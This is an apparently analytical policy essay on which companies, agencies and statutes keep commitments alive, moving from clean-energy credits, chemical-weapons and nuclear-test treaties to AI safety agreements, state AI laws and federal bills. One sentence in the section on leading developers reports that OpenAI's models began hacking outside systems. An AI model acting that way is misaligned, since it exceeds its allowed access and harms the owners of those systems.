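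The survivors were not all old industries either. Large-scale battery storage is new, and so is the advanced drilling that makes geothermal power possible in more places. Republicans view both more favorably than wind and solar. Gazmararian visited Weirton, West Virginia, where a company was building a battery factory on the site of a steel mill. Residents told him that the grid needed storage whether its power came from coal or the sun. Few saw the factory as a climate project. Supporters of nuclear power and manufacturing could also talk about reliable electricity or competition with China.

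The credits for car buyers and homeowners had the weakest defenders. In 2023 about 488,000 people claimed the credit for a new electric vehicle, worth $6,709 on average, according to the Congressional Research Service. Once they had the money, they lost nothing if Congress ended the credit. Future buyers would lose, but most didn't yet know they would be buyers. Carmakers had more at stake, but Gazmararian observed that they seemed to fight harder for the manufacturing credit. That credit went directly to producers, and it kept about half its value.

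No single explanation accounts for every change in the table. Budget pressure best explains the largest cuts, and the influence of oil and farm interests best explains the increases. A favourable image probably mattered most for storage and geothermal, which had less lobbying power. But image and lobbying power are hard to separate, because an industry with allies in the Republican Party usually has a good image there too.

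The repeal also spared many companies that had already invested. Wind and solar projects that started construction before 2025 kept their older credits, and those that could start within a year of the new law still qualified. Owners of existing projects therefore had less to lose from the repeal. The heaviest losses fell on projects that had not yet begun, which had few workers and no income. These protections may have been a success for lobbyists, but they left future projects with fewer allies.

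### Would more time have helped?

Congress partly repealed the law less than three years after passing it, when many of the projects it had encouraged had not started construction. The law may therefore have had too little time to create strong defenders. Factories take years to build, and a company with a full workforce and regular customers has more to defend than one still applying for planning permission. Similarly, Social Security became much harder to attack once millions of people were drawing benefits.

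The evidence gives this reply some support for workers and companies, but much less for voters. Gazmararian and colleagues looked separately at factories that were already operating and found that people nearby still did not credit Biden. Bergquist and Shepherd point out that the two battery plants did not have to wait for the law. Ford and SK On announced the Kentucky plant in 2021, a year before Congress passed it, and both states had been trying to attract a carmaker for decades. Passing the law earlier would probably not have opened the plants sooner.

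*Green Subsidies and Local Transitions* (2026) suggests that many renewable projects were also under way before the law. It compares areas that qualified for the law's fossil-fuel community bonus with other counties with fossil-fuel workers. The qualifying areas gained an average of 82 megawatts of extra renewable capacity, an increase of 33%. Excluding projects that developers had planned before the law, the gain was only 27 megawatts, or 11%. Some of those earlier projects may still have needed the credits to make a profit. But the owner of a project that would have gone ahead anyway had less reason to fight for the law, however long it had been in place.

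The Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's 2010 health insurance law, is the usual example of a law that people rallied to defend. Its main insurance provisions took effect in 2014, only about three and a half years before Republicans failed to repeal it in 2017. Gazmararian thinks it survived because its benefits were personal and easy to trace to the government. Someone with diabetes knew that insurers could no longer refuse to cover them, but to see the clean-energy law's benefit, a worker in a battery plant would need to know how a tax credit had affected an employer's decision about where to build.

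### How a subsidy differs from an agreement

The Inflation Reduction Act was easier to attack than many international rules because it cost the government money every year. Congress could use the savings from ending its subsidies to help pay for tax cuts, whereas repealing a ban on a chemical would free no comparable sum. The same Congress left the AIM Act in force, although Trump's EPA later delayed some of the rules under it. A country that leaves the HFC limits also risks trade restrictions, but no treaty partner could punish the United States for ending a tax credit.

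The vote is therefore little evidence of how well companies could defend an agreement that protects their export markets. It is more useful as a warning against treating investment as a measure of political support. Representatives whose districts had billions of dollars of investment still voted with their party, even though a few votes against it would have been enough to save the law. The law had also passed on a strict party-line vote in 2022, and that fight did not leave it with supporters strong enough to protect it, although Nzelibe's argument about contested treaties might lead one to expect that it would.

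All of the credits were still in force when Trump ordered the second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in January 2025, but they also gave their beneficiaries no reason to defend the agreement itself, because none of them depended on US membership.

Local industry can still change votes when less is at stake for the party. In 2023 the House voted on whether to overturn Biden's pause on new solar tariffs. Twelve Democrats voted to overturn it, against their president, and eight Republicans voted to keep it, against their party. CSIS found that each solar factory in a Democrat's district more than doubled the likelihood of a vote for the tariffs, which would have protected the factory from imports. The vote concerned only the tariffs, so a Democrat could support the local factory without voting down the rest of the president's programme. Solar companies were also divided, because installers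 wanted cheap foreign panels.

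## Do agencies and statutes keep a commitment in force?

Congress cut much of the Inflation Reduction Act within three years, even though it was a statute. A president's own promise is usually weaker, because the next president can drop it with a signature, as Trump did twice with the Paris Agreement. Security agreements are a good test of how much a statute adds, and whether an agency with its own staff and budget adds more. Few companies profit from these agreements, so their defenders are often parts of the government.

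### What each of them adds

To repeal a US statute, both houses of Congress must pass a bill and the president must normally sign it. Suppose that after an election, opponents of a commitment have a 40% chance of holding the presidency and the same chance of holding each house. If the commitment is only an executive promise, there is a 40% chance that the new president opposes it. If it is a statute and the three results are independent, there is only a 6.4% chance (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) that opponents hold the presidency and both houses. But real election results are linked, and if the party that wins the presidency also wins both houses half the time, that chance is 20%.

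Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. Changes to taxes and spending can avoid this requirement through a special budget procedure, which Congress used in 2025 to cut the clean-energy credits. Using that procedure to repeal a regulation such as the AIM Act's cap on HFCs would be much harder.

A statute that implements a treaty can stay in force after the country leaves the treaty, because a president who withdraws cannot repeal the statute without Congress. But Congress can also override a treaty with a later law, as Ginsburg explains in *Locking in Democracy*.

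Statutes also let outsiders challenge agencies in court. Manufacturers could sue the EPA over its HFC delays because the AIM Act limits what the agency may do. Nobody had a comparable case when the United States left the Paris Agreement, because no statute required it to stay. Funding also helps keep a commitment in force. Congress funds most agencies every year and usually starts from last year's figure, so a programme with a budget tends to keep one. However, the annual vote also gives the programme's opponents a regular chance to cut its budget.

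An agency employs people to carry out the commitment. They collect the data that would reveal a breach, and they know which rules work. The agency also acquires clients, such as laboratories with government contracts, who can lobby when its own staff cannot. National ozone offices do some of this for the Montreal Protocol. But an agency's staff may care more about the agency's survival than about the commitment.

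### Chemical companies and the ban on chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans countries from developing, making, stockpiling or using chemical weapons. It also affects ordinary industry, because some ingredients of medicines and pesticides can be turned into weapons. The treaty sorts such chemicals into three schedules. Companies that make them may have to declare what they produce and admit international inspectors.

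Countries that stay out of the treaty face limits on trade with its members. The table combines these limits with estimates that Senator Joe Biden gave at a hearing in April 1997. The limits come from the US government's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, and the estimates from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997).

| Chemicals | US facilities affected | Members' trade with non-members |
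|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons and ingredients with almost no commercial use | 11 | No exports |
| Schedule 2: ingredients with limited commercial use | Fewer than 35 | No imports or exports after April 2000 |
| Schedule 3: ingredients with wide commercial use | About 100 | Exports only with a certificate stating their final use |

The Chemical Manufacturers Association campaigned for ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). Its members had more than 90% of US capacity for making basic chemicals, according to a White House fact sheet, *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. The association had warned that staying out of the treaty could cost $600 million a year in exports. At the hearing, its president, Frederick Webber, corrected this to $500–600 million of imports and exports combined. The industry exported over $60 billion a year, so the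 Schedule 2 ban threatened at most about 1% of its exports. Jesse Helms, the committee's Republican chairman and an opponent of the treaty, said that a single pesticide made up more than half of the corrected figure, and that most of it went to countries that also had not ratified.

The trade penalty therefore explains only part of the industry's support. Webber said that American companies already followed the world's toughest export controls, so the treaty would mostly hold foreign rivals to the same standard. DuPont had wanted something similar from the Montreal Protocol, and one of its executives signed the association's letter to the Senate. The industry also has a reputation to protect, since some of its chemicals could be used to make weapons.

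The companies had helped write the inspection rules and had tested them in advance. In 1989 Will Carpenter of Monsanto, who had led the industry's work on the treaty, warned that a good treaty would mean "significant losses" of confidential information. By 1997 companies could negotiate what inspectors would see on routine visits, and inspectors faced personal liability for leaking secrets.

Some smaller companies still objected. Dixie Chemical of Houston feared that inspectors would learn its production methods. Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, argued that large companies cope well with regulation, which keeps smaller competitors out. If so, large companies had a selfish reason to support the treaty. But about 1,800 of the 2,000 companies affected would only have to tick a box on a form, and an association of mostly small chemical companies also supported ratification.

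The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. Process Engineering's *Chemical weapons ban in force* attributes the votes of most moderate Republicans to support from George H. W. Bush and Robert Dole, and to Bill Clinton's promise to withdraw from the treaty if the spread of chemical weapons threatened US security. Industry support probably helped by weakening the claim that the treaty would hurt American business.

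Congress then passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act in October 1998. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *About the CWC*, the Act lets the government require declarations and inspections, obliges it to protect confidential business information, and sets penalties for violations. An executive order the next year put the Commerce Department in charge of dealing with companies.

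Every member must also have a national authority, an office that deals with other members and with the treaty's international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). These offices typically gather data from companies and pass it on. Many have little legislation to support their work. In July 2023, 26 years after the treaty came into force, the OPCW (2024) counted 128 members whose laws covered all the basic measures, 33 whose laws covered some, and 32 with no legislation.

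The United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons that same month, 11 years after the treaty's extended deadline. It is still a member, and no president has tried to leave, so there has been no test of whether the chemical industry would fight to stay. A government would gain little by leaving a ban on weapons that it no longer has and that most people find abhorrent.

### How the weapons laboratories came to accept a test ban

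The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since September 1992. Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium that year, and Clinton extended it in 1993 while seeking a treaty to ban all nuclear tests. Among the most likely opponents were the government's own laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, which design and maintain American nuclear weapons. Testing was central to their work, and they had traditionally opposed a ban, according to Victor Reis, who ran the Energy Department's weapons programmes at the time (interview in Spivey 2020, *The architect of stockpile stewardship*).

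Reis and senior scientists from the laboratories designed the Stockpile Stewardship Program to replace testing. The laboratories check ageing warheads with computer simulations and with experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Each laboratory got a supercomputer and a large new facility. Livermore's was the National Ignition Facility, which uses lasers to compress and heat fusion fuel. *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016) puts the planned cost at $4–5 billion a year for ten years, about the same as the testing programme. A defence law also required the government to preserve the country's core skills in nuclear weapons.

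The US nuclear weapons laboratories gained a formal say in whether the test ban could continue. Their directors now report every year on the condition of the weapons and whether the country needs to test them. Clinton promised the Senate that if the government lost confidence in a critical weapon, he would be prepared to leave the treaty and test.

This arrangement gave the laboratories a good reason to stop opposing a ban, but a weaker reason to defend one. Like the solvent firm whose substitute sells equally well without the ban, they could expect to keep much of their new income even if testing resumed, because the country would still want supercomputers and lasers. Many of the laboratories' scientists had come for the funding, computers and large experiments, according to Nautilus' *Science Is the New Nuclear Deterrent*, and testing would not take those away.

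### Why the Senate rejected the treaty

Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. Helms then refused to hold hearings on it for two years, while Democrats demanded a vote. In late September 1999 Republican leaders offered a vote at a few days' notice, and Democrats accepted, partly because they feared the treaty would otherwise wait until at least 2001. On 13 October the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48, far short of the two-thirds it needed.

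The result was settled before the laboratories' directors testified on 7 October. Senator Jon Kyl, who led the opposition, said that 34 senators, enough to block any treaty, had agreed by 14 September to vote no. The Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong* also blames partisan hostility and a White House that did little to build support until the final days.

The directors' testimony did not help. *Stockpile Stewardship Tests Weapons By Computer, Not Explosions* (Ellis, 1999) describes them as cautiously optimistic, but they thought it would take another five to ten years to know how well the programme was working. Opponents seized on this, and the next day the directors wrote that they were confident they could maintain the weapons without testing if the programme had full support.

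The Arms Control Association, which favours the treaty, thinks the laboratories stressed the difficulties partly to get larger budgets. An agency that Congress pays to solve a problem has a reason to keep saying the problem is hard. That made the laboratories poor witnesses for a treaty that depended on their success. Their caution was also reasonable, since the programme was only a few years old. Even Reis and his co-authors accept that the Senate's doubts were arguably justified at the time.

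Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico, where Los Alamos and Sandia are located, was among the laboratories' strongest supporters in Congress, but he voted against the test ban treaty. He could support their funding without supporting the treaty because the money did not depend on ratification. But chemical companies would have lost some trade if the Senate had rejected the chemical weapons treaty in 1997. That may help explain why the Senate approved it, though Clinton also had more time that year to bargain with moderate Republicans.

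### Has the programme kept the moratorium going?

The test-ban treaty cannot enter into force until nine more countries ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US moratorium on testing also lacks firm support in statute. The 1992 law banned American tests after September 1996 unless another country tested after that date, and India did so in 1998. Since then, the moratorium has depended on presidents choosing to continue it.

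The stewardship programme has grown since the Senate vote, although *The Decline of the Nuclear Stockpile*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine after the vote, predicted that political support for it would almost surely wane. The programme employs about 8,100 scientists and 13,200 engineers, and its research funding rose from $2 billion in 2019 to $4.2 billion in the 2026 budget request (Prager and Córdova Carrizales, 2026, *Does nuclear stockpile stewardship's science diminish global security?*).

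The programme has probably helped the moratorium last by removing the best technical argument for testing. The first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy review found no need to resume tests, because the laboratories could extend the weapons' lives without them. But the United States had other reasons to hold back. It has carried out 1,030 nuclear tests and China 45, so a general return to testing would probably teach China more. *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) reports experts making this point about America's rivals.

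In October 2025 Trump said he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. That department does not test nuclear weapons, as *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) discusses. The Energy Department does, in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Energy Secretary Chris Wright soon said that the planned tests would not be nuclear explosions. The stewardship programme made this reading possible because officials could carry out the order by continuing their existing work. There is no public evidence that the laboratories persuaded Trump not to order nuclear explosions.

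In 2026 the United States accused China of setting off a very small nuclear explosion in June 2020. China denies testing, and the seismic data are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). As of October 2026, the United States had not resumed explosive nuclear testing, though Trump had not withdrawn his threat to do so. It was using conventional explosives to learn how to detect hidden nuclear tests (Trevithick, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, 2026) and seeking reciprocal visits to nuclear sites with China (Atwood and Winkie, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, 2026).

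Some people with training in stewardship defend the moratorium. One of them, in testimony in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Putting Science to Work for Security*, called renewed testing scientifically unnecessary. But Prager and Córdova Carrizales warn that the stewardship programme could eventually undermine the ban. Since 2018 it has put more emphasis on new warhead designs, and the designers may want to test them.

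### The agency that Congress abolished

Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961, at John F. Kennedy's request, to give arms control its own advocate inside the government. The agency had its own statute and expert staff, and its director could advise the president directly. It helped negotiate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and, later, the chemical weapons and test-ban treaties. It closed on 1 April 1999, when the State Department took over its work.

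The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had about 250 employees, mostly in Washington, so no senator's state depended on it for jobs. It also had no companies to lobby for it, like the laboratories' contractors or the chemical companies. Helms had been trying to abolish it since 1995. On 18 April 1997, Clinton agreed to merge it into the State Department, six days before the vote on the chemical weapons treaty, which Helms had been holding up. Many observers concluded that Clinton agreed to the merger partly to get that vote. Congress ordered the merger in October 1998, in the same large law that contained the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act.

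American work on arms control continued after the merger, whose supporters argued that the subject would get more attention within the State Department. But six months after the agency closed, the Senate rejected the test ban treaty. The Arms Control Association criticises the White House for never appointing a coordinator to win support for the treaty. An independent agency might have pushed harder for a coordinator, but the agency was still open for most of the time that Helms blocked hearings, and it had not persuaded him to hold them.

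### Britain's Climate Change Act

The UK Climate Change Act of 2008 predates the Paris Agreement but is now the main law behind Britain's promise to cut emissions. It originally required an 80% cut from 1990 levels by 2050. Since 2019 it has required net zero by then, meaning the country must remove as much greenhouse gas as it emits. The government must also set a cap on emissions for each five-year period about 12 years in advance. An independent body, the Climate Change Committee, recommends the caps and reports on progress every year, and ministers must respond.

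The committee has outlasted the ministry that was responsible for climate policy. Theresa May closed the Department of Energy and Climate Change in July 2016, the day after she became prime minister. She did not need a vote to do that, but abolishing the committee would have required legislation. In 2019, her government adopted the net-zero target on the committee's advice.

Environmental groups have used the Act to persuade the High Court, in 2022 and again in 2024, that the government's plans for meeting the caps were unlawful. Ministers had to produce better plans, but a court cannot easily make a government carry them out. Governments could also still weaken climate policies without changing the Act, as Rishi Sunak did in 2023 when he delayed a ban on new petrol and diesel cars by five years.

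The House of Commons passed the Act by 463 votes to 3, and the main parties long supported it, but that consensus has broken down. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act if her party won the next election, which is due by August 2029. Reform UK, a right-wing party that was leading the polls, also wanted to abandon net zero. May and the Confederation of British Industry, a large business association, criticised the Conservative plan. At the end of 2025, the Act remained in force and repeal was still an opposition promise.

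If either party won a majority, the Act would have less formal protection than an American statute, because a British government normally controls the House of Commons, and the House of Lords can delay most bills but not block them permanently. The Act's history partly supports Nzelibe's warning about easy ratification. Almost nobody opposed the law when it passed, and it did eventually become an easy target, but only after 17 years and several changes of government.

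### When does an agency protect the commitment?

An agency has the strongest reason to defend a commitment when all its work depends on that commitment. The Climate Change Committee is in this position, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency came close to it. Such agencies are often small and have few clients to help them. The weapons laboratories have much more political support, but they could prosper with or without a test ban. This trade-off between motive and power is hard to avoid because the clients who make an agency powerful usually want its money or services more than they want the commitment.

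A legislature can give a small agency more influence by requiring the government to get its advice before acting. Ministers can reject the Climate Change Committee's recommendations, but they have to explain why in public. The nuclear laboratories' annual assessment has a similar effect, since a president would have trouble justifying a test on technical grounds if the laboratories had found no need for one. This protection depends on honest advice, and the assessment could weaken the testing moratorium if the laboratories came to want tests for new warheads.

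Agencies with widely useful skills can survive by changing their mission. The nuclear laboratories moved from testing weapons to maintaining them without tests, and are now doing more work on new designs. The US AI Safety Institute also got a new name and mission in 2025. An agency's survival is therefore weak evidence that its original commitment is safe, especially if its staff could keep their jobs after the government dropped the commitment.

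## Which AI companies would gain from keeping a safety agreement?

By December 2026 no treaty on AI safety existed for companies to defend. Governments and AI developers had made promises, most of which they could drop without penalty. Developers would have to do most of the work required by a stronger agreement, so they are its most likely opponents. Some companies could still come to depend on such an agreement, as chemical companies did on the ozone treaty.

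### What there is to defend

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four others joined later. Each company promised to publish a framework setting thresholds for intolerable risk from its frontier (most capable) models, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. But each company chooses its own thresholds and can change them, and nobody can fine it for crossing them. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to let it loosen its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

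The European Union's AI Act is the main exception. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to document how the models work. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act is the EU's own law, so the EU can loosen it without the agreement of any country outside the EU.

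After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China said they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. A channel could be valuable in a crisis, but it doesn't limit what any company may build, and no company would lose income if the channel closed.

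On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), it refers only vaguely to future laws. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

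Apart from the EU's rules, companies have little to defend yet. Their interests are mainly useful for predicting how they would respond to an agreement that bound them.

### Leading developers

The largest developers already pay for much of what a safety agreement would require. They test their models for dangerous abilities, publish the results and employ people to write safety frameworks. This spending alone doesn't give them a reason to defend a rule, because they could stop spending if the rule disappeared.

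Suppose a law makes every developer spend $40 million a year on safety tests, and one developer has sales of $1 billion. If the government repeals the law and all the developers stop testing, this developer saves $40 million and keeps the same sales. If it keeps testing while its rivals stop, they release new models sooner and take $100 million of its sales.

| Invented example, in $ millions a year | Income after testing costs, with the law | Income after testing costs, without the law | What the law is worth to the developer |
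|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that would stop testing | 960 | 1,000 | −40 |
| Developer that would keep testing | 960 | 860 | +100 |

Both developers spend the same amount while the law is in force, but only the one that would keep testing without the law has a reason to defend it. A developer might keep testing because its leaders believe in testing, its customers insist on it, or its staff would leave if the developer stopped.

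Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that such pressures are strong. He recalls asking new employees to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices made them choose Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always took more interest in the practice afterward. He also writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. If so, Anthropic is in the second row of the table and would gain from a law that held its rivals to the same standard. But this evidence comes from the head of a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public, and most of it concerns recruitment, not sales.

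A limit on the speed of development would benefit such a company much more than a testing law would. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on risks could keep up. A developer that slows down alone loses customers to those that don't. DuPont wanted a treaty that bound its European rivals for the same reason. The November essay proposes legislation with five elements, including a speed limit to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems would take over building better AI systems.

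Other developers have expressed some support. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk, who controls xAI, both responded favourably to the September essay. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) has a section headed "OpenAI Also Wants to Pace". Basu gives a reason for caution about such statements, citing a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

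Support for a speed limit may also depend on who is ahead. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. A rule that slows everyone equally helps the leader stay in front, so companies that are behind have a reason to oppose it or to demand time to catch up. The leader could change its mind if it fell behind. An agreement that relied on one company's support could therefore lose that support within a year or two, whereas a chemical plant gave its owner a stable interest in an agreement for a decade or more.

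Meta is a more likely opponent. It signed the Seoul commitments and the White House accord, but in July 2025 it refused to sign the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it. Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Since Meta has signed promises it can interpret for itself but refused a text that a regulator will interpret, it is unlikely to defend an enforceable agreement.

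### Smaller and open-weight developers

Most small developers would gain or lose little at first, because existing rules largely exempt them. California's frontier AI law places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would also vary its requirements by developer size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

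An exemption gives a small company a temporary advantage over its larger rivals. The company would benefit from keeping both the law and the exemption, but its interest changes as it approaches the threshold where the exemption ends. Its investors consider that stage earlier, because they make most of their money from the few companies that grow very large, which the laws would eventually cover. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has holdings in many AI start-ups, and its founders are among the largest donors to the campaign against state AI laws, even though those laws spare most start-ups.

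Developers that release open-weight models have a more lasting reason to object. Anyone can download the weights, the numbers that determine how such a model behaves, and run the model on their own computers. The developer can't take the weights back. These developers would therefore find it very hard to follow an agreement that required them to monitor users or withdraw a dangerous model, and it might amount to a ban on releasing their strongest models.

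Open-weight companies may still accept rules that leave their business intact. The French developer Mistral lobbied against strict rules for general-purpose models during negotiations over the EU's AI Act, but signed the code of practice in 2025. This shows that a company can come to accept a rule it opposed, but it is not evidence that Mistral would fight to keep it.

Foreign competition makes the problem worse. If American developers had to follow costly rules while customers could freely download Chinese models, the Americans would lose sales, as DuPont did after the US ban on CFCs in aerosols. They would have more reason to support an agreement that also bound Chinese developers. The US–China dialogue therefore matters to the domestic politics of AI safety, but it has not yet produced any limits for companies to support.

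### Chip makers and cloud providers

Chip makers earn more when developers train larger models and run them more often, so an agreement that limited either would cut their sales. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, signed the White House accord, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the ceremony that "safety is how trust is earned". But the accord does not limit the use of chips.

Nvidia's lobbying on trade is a better guide. In 2025 it publicly opposed the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made American companies offer advanced chips to US buyers before selling them to China. Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. An agreement on those terms would keep Nvidia out of part of a large market, so the company would probably gain only from an agreement that relaxed the controls.

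An agreement could also create demand for chips that can prove where they are or how their owners are using them, which some researchers have proposed as a way to check compliance. If large data centres could use only these chips, their owners would have to replace older ones, and the companies that made the new chips would lose sales if the rule ended. These chips are one of the closest parallels to DuPont's substitutes. But when US lawmakers proposed in 2025 to require location checks, Nvidia argued publicly against building in "backdoors" or "kill switches", which it said would make its chips less secure. A smaller chip maker with no existing sales to protect might be more willing to invest in chips that can be checked.

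Cloud providers rent out the computers that many developers use to train their models. They could check who their customers are and how much computing they use, and in January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that they do this for foreign customers. The checks would cost money, but if an agreement allowed large training runs only in approved data centres, companies that could no longer use their own machines would become customers of the biggest providers.

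The largest cloud providers also develop AI models or invest in companies that do. Google builds its own models, Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. These companies might earn little from approved data centres compared with what they could lose if an agreement slowed the development of their own or their partners' models.

### Security firms and insurers

Security firms would have more customers under an agreement that required developers to protect their models from theft. Developers already have strong commercial reasons to prevent theft, since a stolen model could help a competitor, so most of their security spending would continue without a rule. Only the protection that developers would not pay for on their own, such as defences against a foreign intelligence service, would depend on the agreement.

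That extra market might be large for a specialist firm but would have very few buyers. A security firm that gets most of its income from three developers is unlikely to lobby for a rule that all three oppose. It would be more likely to defend an agreement that also covered data centres, chip factories and the many companies that run powerful models, because no single customer could then punish the firm.

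Insurers could gain if a law made AI developers buy insurance. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires the operator of a large nuclear reactor to have as much private insurance as it can buy, about $500 million for each site. Insurers would lose those premiums if Congress dropped the requirement. None of the AI agreements described above includes a similar requirement.

Without such a requirement, many insurers may prefer to avoid covering AI risks. In late 2025 several, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. An insurer cannot easily price cover for a disaster that has never happened, and one faulty model could harm thousands of policyholders at once. Common safety standards would make pricing easier, but insurers can also write their own. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting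 Company, a start-up launched in 2025, sells insurance tied to a private standard without needing an international agreement.

### State laws as a test

American state laws are the closest existing test of which AI companies would defend a safety agreement, because they bind leading developers and opponents have already attacked them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) examines the three states with such laws, California, New York and Illinois. All three laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

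California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, and release a report with each new frontier model. They have 15 days to report a serious safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also give employees a way to raise concerns anonymously.

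New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Companies must comply from January 2027. Illinois has since enacted its own law, SB 315.

These laws create some work for lawyers, security staff and the people who test models. But many large developers had already promised in Seoul to publish a framework, and much of what they write for California should also work for the other two states. The fines are also small. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. The American Enterprise Institute, which generally favours free markets, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes so fast.

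Low costs make the laws easier for companies to accept but give them less reason to care whether the laws survive. SB 53 doesn't keep any product off the market, so a company that follows it earns nothing extra. At most, the company gains some assurance that its rivals are also following their published frameworks.

State officials have so far defended these laws more forcefully than companies have. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years by adding a moratorium to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which also cut the clean-energy credits. Forty attorneys general from both parties opposed the moratorium, as did 17 Republican governors, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The moratorium threatened laws that state officials had written or enforced, whereas the Paris Agreement had given states no powers to lose. The Senate also voted on the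 moratorium separately, so senators could reject it without voting against Trump's tax cuts.

Trump then pursued some of the same goals without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His administration also pressured Republican states directly. In Utah, a frontier AI bill by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia died in the state senate after the administration sent a letter calling it "unfixable". Fiefia later won a state senate seat from the incumbent, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports.

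### One national rule

Companies that sell nationwide usually prefer one national law to many state laws, but that preference alone doesn't mean they oppose regulation. Manufacturers wanted a national HFC law partly because 13 states had passed their own, and the resulting law capped supply nationwide. A company's support for a national law should be judged mainly by whether that law is at least as strict as the state laws it would displace.

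In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have pre-empted state regulation for three years and, in return, required large developers to publish safety frameworks and hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed to check whether developers follow their frameworks. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reports that in July the pair turned the parts on frontier developers into a stand-alone bill, the FRONTIER Act.

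The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents large technology companies, welcomed the June draft's support for shared research computing, international standards, the exchange of information about cyberattacks and more efficient data centres. All of these would help its members. The council did not mention the outside checks in the statement quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the bill would turn the current minimum standard for state laws into a national maximum. A commission of House Democrats said the draft could not serve as a basis for negotiations.

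In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). These figures closely match California's definition of a catastrophic risk. But the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the opinions of the department or the outside evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

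| Proposal | Outside checks on large developers | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Required, by licensed organisations | Pre-empts state AI regulation for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Required, by organisations that must meet federal standards | Pre-empts frontier AI laws but not, for example, child safety laws |
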